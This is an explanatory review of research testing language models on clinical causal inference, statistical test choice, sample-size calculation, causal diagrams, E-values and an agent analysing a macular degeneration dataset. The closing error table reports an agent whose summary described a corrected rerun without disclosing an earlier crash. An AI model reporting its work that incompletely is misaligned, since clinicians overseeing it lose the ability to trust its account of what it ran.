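Researchers can avoid the problem of valid alternatives by simulating the data, because they then know the true effect. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets that covers 15 kinds of mistake, including Simpson's paradox, selection bias and errors about mediators.

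Each kind of mistake has five questions that give progressively less help. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it, asks whether the paradox is present, and requests confidence intervals. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome, which is closer to what a non-specialist researcher would ask.

Under direct prompting, the models read the data and answered. Under code-assisted prompting, they wrote code to analyse the data, then interpreted the output. The scores below are percentages of the available points.

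| Model | Average, direct | Average, with code | Easiest questions, direct | Hardest questions, direct | Hardest questions, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.0 | 44.6 | 59.9 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 30.8 | 33.5 | 45.6 | 16.5 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.9 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.7 | 30.8 | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

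Under direct prompting, every model's score fell by more than half when the hints were removed. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in its response to the Paxlovid graph, and here it appears across many kinds of mistake. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because the easy questions also specify what a complete answer should contain. A model that adjusted correctly but didn't volunteer a confidence interval might lose points on a hard question. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

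Writing code raised every model's average score, but it did not raise scores on every kind of problem. For example, o4-mini's score on confounding rose from 37.3 to 61.7, while its score on working out what causes what fell from 38.1 to 25.1. Code can quickly calculate an adjusted effect, but the model still has to choose which variables to adjust for.

Du and colleagues also tested whether models use the data they are given. They generated random numbers for temperature, ice cream sales and drownings, so that none of the three affected the others. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still identified temperature as a confounder. This is less of a problem at the design stage, because a good adviser would also suspect temperature before looking at any data. It becomes a serious problem when a model reports that the data confirm the confounding.

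In another test, the researchers simulated data in which a drink either improved or damaged health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini judged the drink by its name, whatever the data showed. Claude ignored the name but concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than chance. A clinician who describes a drug as "promising" might influence a model in a similar way.

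Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a test from psychological research on superstition in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients and showing whether each patient had received a treatment and whether they had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. For example, 20 of 50 treated patients and 20 of 50 untreated patients might recover. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0, meaning that it did not work, to 100.

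The median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correct answer was 0, which GPT-4o-Mini never gave, Claude gave 4.6% of the time and Gemini gave 20.5% of the time. Made-up names for diseases and drugs did not lower the ratings, so the models weren't just relying on what they had read about real treatments.

A rating above 0 can be reasonable, because twenty patients are too few to rule out an effect and a cautious person might choose a low number to express doubt. Carro and colleagues note that models may also avoid the ends of a scale. They had no human comparison group and did not ask the models to work through the problem before answering. But none of this explains a typical rating of 75 for a treatment that made no difference. A clinician with a small case series could easily give a model this sort of evidence.

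### Choosing a test and calculating a sample size

Models do better when the question is narrow and contains all the necessary information. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests*, Paolella and Tadinada (2026) turned the aims of 40 published studies into questions about which statistical test to use. Grok 4.3 and Microsoft Copilot each named the published test or an equivalent in 34 cases (85%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 32 (80%) and ChatGPT-5.5 in 30 (75%). The researchers used the free versions and submitted the questions between 2025 and early 2026. For systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, the models got only five or six out of ten right.

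With only 40 questions, the gap between 34 and 30 could easily be chance. Paolella and Tadinada asked each question once, and a single reviewer scored most of the answers. They also treated the published test as correct, though they acknowledge that published research often misuses statistics. A study with the wrong time zero is still flawed even if it uses the correct statistical test.

Sample size calculations are easier to check. In *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, Sebo and Wang (2025) gave 24 standard problems to GPT-4 in January 2025 and to GPT-4o in April, testing each model twice. The answers differed from the correct figure by 2.8% to 5.1% on average, and most errors were below 5%. Wrong answers more often gave too few patients than too many.

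Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, found a much larger error on a more realistic problem. They asked GPT-4o how many patients a trial would need to compare survival on two treatments for pancreatic cancer. Median survival was 12 months with the standard drug and an expected 18 months with the new one. They specified an 80% chance of detecting the difference, equal groups, two years of follow-up and an allowance for 15% dropout. Standard software gave 334 patients. In ten separate chats with the same wording, GPT-4o's answers ranged from 78 to 665, with a median of 84.

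The mistake is visible in the formula for the number of deaths the trial must observe:

deaths = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₁ × p₂ × (ln HR)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients in each group, both 0.5, and HR is the hazard ratio, 12/18 or about 0.67. The formula gives 7.84 / (0.25 × 0.164), or about 191 deaths. In nine of the ten chats, GPT-4o left out p₁ × p₂ and got about 48 deaths. After allowing for dropouts and patients who would survive the study, it recommended about 84 patients instead of 334. By the same formula, a trial that small would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference. In the remaining chat, GPT-4o included the proportions but confused the total number of deaths with the number per group, so its answer was about twice the correct one.

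When the statisticians asked GPT-4o to check whether it had accounted for the group proportions, it corrected the calculation every time, giving answers between 311 and 350. But only someone who already suspected the mistake would ask that question. A novice could more easily repeat the original question in several new chats, which would sometimes reveal a problem, but here most of the chats gave roughly the same wrong answer. Newer models did better, though not reliably. In three attempts each, o3 gave 84, 84 and 333, and o4-mini gave 334, 334 and 81.

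Dobler and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o explained a causal analysis better than it coded one. Some patients in a lung cancer trial had switched from the control treatment to the new drug, and the statisticians wanted to know what would have happened if nobody had switched. In all ten chats, GPT-4o defined the question correctly, explained why ordinary regression would be biased and suggested suitable methods, but it never produced fully correct code. A clinician who judged the advice by the explanation would have been too confident in the analysis.

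Asking each question only once, as Paolella and Tadinada did, can't show whether the same user would get the same advice again. In another of the tutorial's tasks, o4-mini combined the same published data in ten chats and gave ten different sets of results. Its overall estimate of how often a breast cancer returned ranged from 0% to 15%, while the statisticians' estimate was 8%.

### Do newer models still fail?

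Most of these results come from models far behind the best ones of late 2026. In November, *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested some more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, on choosing statistical designs for 617 early cancer trials. In these trials, doctors give small groups of patients increasing doses, and the design determines when to raise the dose.

The benchmark avoids two weaknesses of earlier comparisons by taking its correct answers from a decision tree based on current expert practice, rather than from the original investigators' choices, and by accepting any design from the same class as the experts' choice. The answers still reflect one group's view of good practice, and the experts had to correct some of them. They reviewed 51 trials initially labelled as testing drug combinations and moved 31 to the single-drug category.

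The same class of design is right for 425 of the 475 trials to which the decision tree assigned a design. An adviser who always recommended that class would be right 89% of the time but wrong on every trial that needed a different one. Tang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each class. The figures below are averages over five models.

| Information given to the model | Balanced accuracy |
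|---|---|
| Background and aims only | 22.5% |
| Also details from the protocol | 30.7% |
| Protocol details and facts that experts had inferred | 53.1% |
| Protocol details and the experts' decision tree | 54.7% |
| All of these | 72.8% |

The inferred facts were ones that the protocol did not state but a specialist could work out. The models' most common error was misjudging whether side effects could still appear after doctors had to decide on the next dose. They also recognised only 20% to 45% of the trials that needed a design for drug combinations.

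Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 scored above average, at 76% and 79%, when they had everything, but this resembles an open-book exam because the correct answers came from the same facts and the same tree. The upper rows of the table are a warning for non-specialist researchers, who may not know which unstated facts matter and so may never give them to the model. The lower rows offer some hope, because a good decision tree helped about as much as the experts' inferences did. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from one elaborate prompt over another, so the content of the guidance may matter more than the style of the prompt.

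The newest models have done well on questions with invented data. In *CausalDS*, a model reads a story about how some variables affect one another, examines a dataset and answers questions. Some questions ask for an effect that can't be estimated from the data, so the model should decline to estimate it. On the tasks with a single right answer, including those where the model should decline, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 68.6%, but its provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers, so this may understate its ability.

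GPT-6 Astra was also more consistent. It passed 94.1% of these tasks in all three runs, whereas GPT-5.5 passed 94.1% at least once but only 70.6% in all three. A user who asked GPT-5.5 only once could therefore get a failing answer on a task it sometimes passes.

These results suggest that the best models no longer have much difficulty reasoning from a causal structure that someone describes to them. The stories in *CausalDS* include that structure, along with any important unmeasured variable, but a clinician planning the steroid study would have to describe it, or the model would have to ask. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 still had trouble when the description left out important facts. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, so their studies can't show whether those models would notice the missing facts and ask about them.

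## Tests on confounders, causal diagrams and sensitivity analysis

The best recent models reason well from a causal structure that someone describes to them. For a clinical study, that description is usually a causal diagram, which a non-specialist researcher may want the model to draw. In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared diagrams from six models with diagrams drawn by medical experts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, LLaMA and OpenBioLLM, which has extra training on medical text. The paper identifies most of them only by family name.

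### Diagrams of a whole disease

One diagram was about pregnancy complications in 3,856 first-time mothers and had 13 variables, such as age, smoking and pre-eclampsia. The other was about neurological injury in 71 children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. This diagram had eight variables, such as low blood pressure and high lactate.

The researchers tried two ways of asking. First they asked about one pair of variables at a time and accepted only yes-or-no answers. Then they described the study, listed all the variables and asked for every direct causal link, with reasons. They asked each question five times and combined the answers, leaving out any link that would create a loop.

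Asking the models about one pair of variables at a time worked badly. Eight variables allow 56 arrows, because each pair can have an arrow in either direction. LLaMA produced 46 of them and OpenBioLLM 43. Models often produced arrows in both directions between the same two variables, which a causal diagram doesn't allow. Asking for the whole diagram at once brought every model's answers closer to the experts' in both subjects, so a clinician should probably ask that way.

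The table gives results for whole diagrams. "Arrows to change" is the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse to turn the model's diagram into the experts' diagram. "Wrong conclusions" is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the model's diagram leads to a wrong conclusion about how changing the first would affect the second.

| Source of the diagram | ECMO: arrows to change | ECMO: wrong conclusions (of 56) | Pregnancy: arrows to change | Pregnancy: wrong conclusions (of 156) |
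|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 5 | 17 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 0 | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 15 | 20 | 53 |
| Gemini | 9 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| OpenBioLLM | 9 | 19 | 32 | 54 |
| LLaMA | 14 | 12 | 26 | 53 |
| Best algorithm using data alone | 8.0 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 80.6 |

The counts imply that the experts' ECMO diagram had eight arrows, so a diagram with no arrows would have been eight changes away from it. Only Claude and DeepSeek did better than that. On pregnancy, all the models drew more accurate conclusions than the algorithms that used only data, but even the best model, Gemini, was wrong about one pair in four.

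DeepSeek's ECMO diagram had six arrows that the experts' diagram lacked, but it led to no wrong conclusions. The extra arrows would only make a researcher adjust for more variables than necessary. A missing arrow can be worse, because it can lead a researcher to overlook a confounder.

The researchers then deleted arrows that the patient data did not support or that ran backwards in time. This made most of the ECMO diagrams more like the experts' diagram. But DeepSeek's wrong conclusions rose from 0 to an average of 4.2, so the procedure must have deleted correct arrows. With data on only 71 children, a real effect can easily go undetected. A clinician who asks a model for a diagram and then crosses out every link that isn't statistically significant could make the same mistake.

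The experts' diagrams are also an imperfect standard. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams cover only known relationships, and they think two of the arrows they counted against Gemini may be real. They recommend using a model's diagram as a first draft. That seems reasonable for a researcher who can correct the draft, but a non-specialist may not know which arrows are missing.

### Diagrams of single patients

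In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (August 2026) report much closer agreement with experts on a different kind of diagram. They studied 11 changes that a San Francisco hospital was considering to shorten patients' stays, such as faster imaging and earlier discharge planning. The hospital had not yet introduced these changes, so it had no data on their effects.

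GPT-5-mini read each patient's record and drew a diagram in which an arrow from one event to another means that the second had to wait for the first. If doctors started antibiotics because a scan showed an infection, an arrow runs from the scan to the antibiotics. The researchers divided the work into five prompts and told the model to support its answers with quotations from the record. They also told it to work backwards from discharge and from the events that the change being studied would affect, which helps it find common causes. They then estimated how much earlier each patient would have gone home with the change. The model produced 1,531 diagrams, and the whole experiment cost $490 in model fees.

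Five members of the hospital's improvement team checked 24 diagrams, 12 for each of two proposed changes. For early discharge planning, they accepted 92% of the model's arrows, and the diagrams included 80% of the arrows they thought should be there. For faster imaging, the figures were 94% and 86%.

Correcting the diagrams left the estimated time saved unchanged for 19 of the 24 patients. But for faster imaging, the average over 12 patients changed by 8.1 hours, which is large compared with the estimated saving of roughly 20 hours per eligible patient. At most four of those 12 estimates can have changed, so the ones that did must have shifted by about a day on average.

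The method of checking probably inflates the model's scores. The checkers' initials all match names in the paper's author list, and they corrected the model's diagrams instead of drawing their own. People who start from a finished diagram may accept arrows they would not have drawn themselves. The checkers also judged only the events that the model had extracted, so leaving out an important event would not have lowered these scores. Mathur and colleagues' experts drew their diagrams separately, which is a harder test.

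The task was also easier in one important way, because hospital records often include the reason one event followed another. They may not include the reason doctors gave steroids to some patients and not others. Vossler and colleagues warn that a correct diagram is less plausible when a change affects complex treatment.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When a confounder was not recorded, researchers can still do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a result would change if an assumption, such as no unmeasured confounding, were false.

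Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders comes from the debate over smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the claim that a hidden factor, rather than smoking, explained why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer. If so, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody had found such a factor. Epidemiologists call the general rule the Cornfield inequality.

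VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, build on a more precise version. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*, after adjustment for everything the researchers measured. The most it can inflate a risk ratio is the bounding factor:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

To explain away an observed risk ratio RR, B must be at least as large as RR. The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Writing E for both gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0. The solution is:

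E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For example, a study of smoking and pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) found a ratio of 2.132 for people who had ever smoked. The E-value is 2.132 + √(2.132 × 1.132) = 3.69. A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if its ratios with smoking and with the disease were both 3.69.

The two associations don't have to be equal. The same study found a ratio of 1.341 for people whose mothers had smoked, which has an E-value of 2.02. A confounder that was twice as common among these people and tripled the risk of fibrosis would have a bounding factor of 2 × 3 / (2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5. That is enough to explain away the ratio of 1.341, even though one association is slightly below the E-value.

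The E-value formula always assumes the worst case, but how much the confounder actually raises the risk ratio depends on how common it is. If 50% of the unexposed and 100% of the exposed have it, the risk ratio rises by the full factor of 1.5. If 10% and 20% have it, the factor is (1 + 2 × 0.2) / (1 + 2 × 0.1), or about 1.17, and at 1% and 2% it is only 1.02.

For a protective association, the researcher must first invert the ratio. A ratio of 0.94 becomes 1/0.94 = 1.064, which gives an E-value of 1.32.

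### Four models and 11 estimates

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, March 2026) tested whether models could do this work for clinicians. It tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 estimates from four published studies. Three estimates linked kinds of smoke exposure to pulmonary fibrosis, four linked weight loss to back pain, three linked Alzheimer's treatments to five-year survival, and one linked industrial pollutants called PCBs to high blood pressure.

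The researchers told each model to act as an expert in causal inference who understood E-values. They gave it the study's exposure, outcome, size of association and measured variables. They then asked it to calculate the E-value, judge whether unmeasured confounding could explain the result, and name three possible unmeasured confounders.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got all 11 E-values right without seeing the formula. DeepSeek got none exactly right, and ten of its answers were too high, by up to 0.23. Such errors matter most for weak associations. For donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, DeepSeek's answer was about 1.58 instead of 1.39, which makes the result look more robust to unmeasured confounding than it is.

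The paper gives a misleading formula for the E-value, RR + √(RR × |RR − 1|), with an absolute value and no instruction to invert ratios below 1. For a ratio of 0.94, this gives 1.18 instead of 1.32. The correct E-values for the four back-pain estimates run from 1.32 to 1.92, but the printed formula gives values between 1.18 and 1.20 for all of them. Three of the models avoided these errors, so on this narrow task, asking one of them was safer than copying the paper's formula.

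However, the calculations were simple. All 11 published E-values come from the basic formula, but VanderWeele and Ding give different versions for some common outcomes. In one of their examples, the odds ratio for being overweight at age 20 after shorter breastfeeding is 1.47. Because being overweight is common, the researcher should take the square root of the odds ratio first, which gives an E-value of 1.71. The basic formula would give 2.30 without this step. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether the models would identify such a case.

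They also left out confidence intervals, which a good adviser would have asked for. VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the end of the interval closest to no effect. If the interval includes no effect, that E-value is 1, however large the E-value for the point estimate is.

### Judging whether confounding explains the result

For the second task, the models had to choose whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain the association away.

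| Association | E-value | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs and high blood pressure | 4.25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Ever smoking and fibrosis | 3.69 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Mother's or household smoking and fibrosis; weight loss of 10%, 15% or 20% and back pain | 1.74 to 2.02 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
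| Donepezil and survival | 1.39 | Possibly | Highly likely | Highly likely | Possibly |
| Memantine or no drug and survival | 1.32 | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Possibly |
| Weight loss of 5% and back pain | 1.32 | Possibly | Highly likely | Possibly | Possibly |

Xiang and colleagues consider the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appropriate because they mostly follow the size of the E-value, but that is not evidence that the answers are correct. Someone who knew nothing about medicine could reproduce all of Claude's answers by choosing "unlikely" for E-values above 3, "highly likely" for those below 1.5 and "possibly" for those in between. ChatGPT and Gemini gave different answers for back pain and Alzheimer's disease at the same E-value, so their answers may also depend on the condition.

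The researchers could check the arithmetic against known answers, but nobody knows whether confounding explains these 11 results, so they planned to use the original studies' conclusions as the standard. The Alzheimer's study had no clear conclusion, and the smoking study's conclusion was that confounding was an implausible explanation for all three of its estimates. ChatGPT answered "possibly" for two of those three. Xiang and colleagues count this in ChatGPT's favour because the original conclusion did not distinguish between stronger and weaker associations. They may be right, but this means they are no longer scoring the models against the original studies.

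DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time, which is unhelpful but hard to call wrong.

### Naming the confounders

The third task is the most useful for study design, because a researcher who knows about a confounder in advance can arrange to measure it. For the Alzheimer's study, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all named disease severity, an obvious concern, as it was in the steroid study. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep and stress instead. A clinician who asked only ChatGPT could have planned the study without recording severity.

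Xiang and colleagues describe all the suggestions as reasonable, but they did not score them or ask experts to make their own lists. Some of the suggestions are doubtful. Gemini suggested that patients' adherence to their Alzheimer's drugs might be a confounder, but adherence comes after the choice of treatment and can't have caused it. Claude suggested chronic respiratory disease for the smoking study, but smoking can cause such disease, so the disease may be a mediator. Gemini also suggested a genetic predisposition to high blood pressure, which is a confounder only if it is also related to PCB exposure.

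Other suggestions were very good. For the PCB study, Claude named fish consumption, which could affect both PCB exposure and blood pressure. Such a list could be useful to a researcher who checks that each item is a confounder, but the researcher would still need another source for the confounders the model missed.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with structured prompts can help assess unmeasured confounding and so support study design. They provide good evidence that three of the models can do simple E-value calculations, but weaker evidence that the models can name confounders. The models' answers on whether confounding explains a result reveal little about their judgement. The prompts also specified which method to use, so the test can't show whether a model would suggest a sensitivity analysis to a clinician who had never heard of one.

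### The dispute over E-values

Epidemiologists disagree about how much to conclude from the size of an E-value. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) argue that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also worry that a high E-value can be falsely reassuring, because dozens of weak confounders might together have a large effect.

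The same three researchers then checked how people were using E-values. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020), they found 516 E-values in 87 papers. The median was 1.82 when authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 when they thought it was likely. The size of the E-value therefore seems to have had little to do with what authors concluded about confounding. Only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

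The models compare fairly well with those authors. For the five estimates with E-values between 1.74 and 2.02, all four models answered that confounding was "possibly" an explanation, not an unlikely one. But a clinician who gets an E-value and a confident paragraph in a few seconds has even less reason to think about the subject, which is what the critics feared.

Sander Greenland made the opposite objection, that a low E-value can make a good study look weak. Adjusting for age and sex, for example, may already remove much of the confounding from unmeasured factors related to them.

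Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both objections can be right. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether anti-inflammatory painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 recorded variables as the only confounders so that they could omit some and measure the effect on the estimate. The risk ratio was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 after adjustment for all 14 variables, so the unadjusted estimate was only about 7% too high.

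The E-value for a risk ratio of 1.24 is 1.79. Together, the 14 hidden variables had associations of 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with psychiatric diagnosis, both far above that E-value. By the bounding formula, the true risk ratio could have been as low as 0.13. It was actually far higher, because those two associations come from comparing the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which hardly any patients have. Adjusting for just the five most influential variables brought the error below 1%.

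VanderWeele and Ding had already rejected any fixed cut-off for a large E-value, saying that its meaning depends on the exposure, the outcome and what the study has adjusted for. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) write that an E-value of 2 may be more reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, where some known risk factors multiply the risk by five or ten. They accept that several unmeasured confounders together can have very large associations, but reply that a researcher who knows of many strong ones should look for better data.

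Some defenders of the E-value accept that it contains no information beyond the estimate, but argue that most people can't convert one to the other in their heads. This is a good argument for calculating it, and a language model makes the calculation easier still. But an easier calculation does not help researchers judge whether unmeasured confounding could plausibly explain the result, which requires information from outside the formula.

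In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) point out that papers often do worse without E-values. Of 69 comparison papers that did not report them, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They recommend that researchers name specific confounders, report an E-value for the confidence interval, and compare E-values with the associations found for measured variables or reported in earlier studies. A clinician could ask a model to help with each step, and could check the figures it finds against the original papers.

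*Causality or confounding?* shows why it can be difficult to judge whether a confounder is strong enough to explain an association. It examines the association between ultra-processed food and weight gain. A tendency to overeat was a plausible confounder, and its association with weight gain was strong enough. But the data were too limited to reliably estimate its association with eating ultra-processed food. An AI assistant asked for that estimate should report that it is unknown.

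Critics and defenders agree that the E-value covers only confounding. It can mislead when a design has another flaw, as in the Barcelona COVID-19 study, where the hazard ratio was 0.66 with immortal time and 0.79 without it. With VanderWeele and Ding's conversion for common outcomes, the E-values are about 2.00 and 1.63, so the flawed analysis looks more robust to confounding than the corrected one. A model that receives only the finished estimate, as the models did here, cannot detect the flaw.

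Researchers could test a model's judgement about confounding more directly by copying the Swedish study. They could hide some known confounders, give the model the incomplete result and compare its answer with the fully adjusted result.

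## Agents that plan and run a whole analysis

An agent with access to patient data can do more than advise. It can draft the plan, write and run the code, and report the results, so a clinician may never look at the steps in between. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, examined those steps one at a time. (This is a different team from the one that wrote about causal discovery.)

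### One eye study, analysed 27 times

The data came from a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The patients had received injections for it at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The original study measured how long eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to fall to poor vision (35 letters or fewer). Fu was its first author, and its data and code are public.

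Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026 in three modes. In Chat mode it converses but can't run scripts by itself. In Code mode it writes and runs code on the user's computer. Cowork mode gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language.

They also varied the instructions. In some runs, the agent received only the data and had to propose research questions. In others, it received the three aims and had to write an analysis plan and carry it out. In the rest, it received a full plan, drafted from the original study's methods section, and only had to carry it out. They ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total.

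The agent proposed 18 research questions. Two researchers with experience in ophthalmology gave them average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. The more original questions, such as those on withheld injections and ethnic differences, scored only 2.0 for feasibility because the dataset lacked variables required to answer them. The paper is inconsistent about which modes produced these questions, so it is of little use to clinicians choosing a mode.

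In all nine plans, the agent chose survival curves and Cox regression, which produces hazard ratios. These methods were suitable, but the choice was fairly easy because each aim concerned the time until something happened. More impressively, the agent also proposed a landmark analysis in every plan to deal with immortal time and selection bias. A landmark analysis measures time from a fixed later date and includes only patients still under observation then.

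The code was less reliable. The hazard ratios below compare eyes whose starting vision differed by five letters, so the reference value of 1.434 means that the eyes with better starting vision reached good vision at a 43% higher rate.

| Instructions | Runs | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Aims only | Chat 1 | 5,794 | Script crashed |
| Aims only | Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | About 1.44 |
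| Aims only | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 |
| Aims only | Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| Aims only | Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 |
| Full plan | Chat 1 | 5,978 | 1.260 |
| Full plan | Chat 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 |
| Full plan | Chat 3, Code 3 | 5,978 | About 1.43 |
| Full plan | Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.264 |
| Full plan | Code 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 |
| Full plan | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
| Full plan | Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
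| Full plan | Cowork 3 | No output | No output |

All six Chat and Code runs that received only the aims wrongly excluded 184 eyes because their code used a strict inequality, such as "more than" instead of "at least", which drops every eye exactly on the boundary. One Cowork run was also 184 eyes short. The loss was about 3% of the cohort and hardly changed the results, but in another dataset the same mistake might exclude the patients who died on the first day.

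Five of these runs also reported the hazard ratio per letter of starting vision (1.075) instead of the usual ratio per five letters. The figure is correct, but a clinician who doesn't notice the unit might think that starting vision hardly matters. The ratio per five letters is about 1.44 (1.075⁵).

The full plan corrected the cohort in seven of the eight completed runs. But all eight included the number of injections in the model, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. The number of injections grows during follow-up and depends partly on how the eye responds, so adjusting for it can distort the association with starting vision. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of the runs but stayed within 0.5% of the reference in the other four, and it is unclear why.

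On this one figure, the agent did better with less guidance. Seven of the nine runs with only the aims came close to the reference, compared with four of the nine with a full plan. Nine runs of each kind are far too few to show that detailed plans do harm, but the results don't support the idea that a detailed plan makes the code safe.

The second Cowork run with a full plan had the strangest errors. To handle variables that change over time, the analyst divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row of data for each. The original analysis had 35,949 rows, but the agent switched from R to Python and produced 83,088. The model's concordance then rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will have the event first, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The higher figure makes the broken analysis look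 better than the original, so a clinician would probably welcome it.

In the same run, the agent also reversed a result. It reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and confidently explained it.

A clinician reviewer judged the 17 narratives on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the original paper. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor issues and two had clinically meaningful errors. One error was the reversed result. The other was a claim that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach good vision, when the original study found no such difference.

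Of the eight satisfactory narratives, seven came from runs that used a wrong cohort or the excluded variable. All eight came from runs with hazard ratios close to the reference, so the reviewer reasonably approved them. But a clinician who reads only a well-written narrative can't tell whether the code behind it followed the plan.

### Why good plans and repeated runs gave little protection

The two best plans led to some of the worst results. One specified that the model should treat vision as a number, in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The other explicitly excluded the number of injections, but the code included it. The vaguest plan led to the correct cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427.

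Wu and colleagues suggest that language models write text and code through functionally separate processes, though they also mention limits on how much text the model can handle at once. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A simpler explanation accounts for the 184 eyes. Even an excellent plan can omit whether a boundary value counts, but the code has to use one rule or the other, so the model uses its usual one. The full plan specified the rule, and the boundary error mostly disappeared.

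The injections need a different explanation, because the plan was explicit about them. Wu and colleagues propose that models are more reliable at including what a plan calls for than at omitting what it deliberately leaves out. The number of injections appears in the data and in the plan's own discussion, and code for this kind of analysis usually includes variables that change over time. The explanation is plausible but rests on one variable in one dataset.

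Repeating the analysis was not a reliable safeguard, because the runs were not independent and the same model tended to make the same boundary error in each one. A majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong cohort by seven to two. A user who saw identical cohorts from all six Chat and Code runs might still feel sure that they were correct, because if each run had an independent 30% chance of making the error, all six would make it only 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). Dobler and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-4o repeated one sample size error in nine chats out of ten.

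Disagreement between runs is more informative. A careful user who saw the two Cowork runs with 5,978 eyes would have known that something needed checking, but someone who used only Code mode would have seen no disagreement.

### The error list and the cost of checking

Wu and colleagues sorted the failures into 11 patterns and suggested a check for each. The table gives the ones most useful to a non-specialist researcher.

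| Stage | What went wrong | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | It said that the number of injections "may be used" | Give firm instructions and avoid words like "may" |
| Cohort | A strict inequality dropped 184 eyes | State whether each boundary value is in or out |
| Model | The code included an excluded variable | Compare the model formula with the plan line by line |
| Data structure | A change of programming language more than doubled the rows | Specify the language and check the row count |
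| Diagnostics | No run tested the model's assumptions | Require specific tests in the plan |
| Results | The summary described a corrected rerun without disclosing the crash | Check that the summary and script come from the same run |
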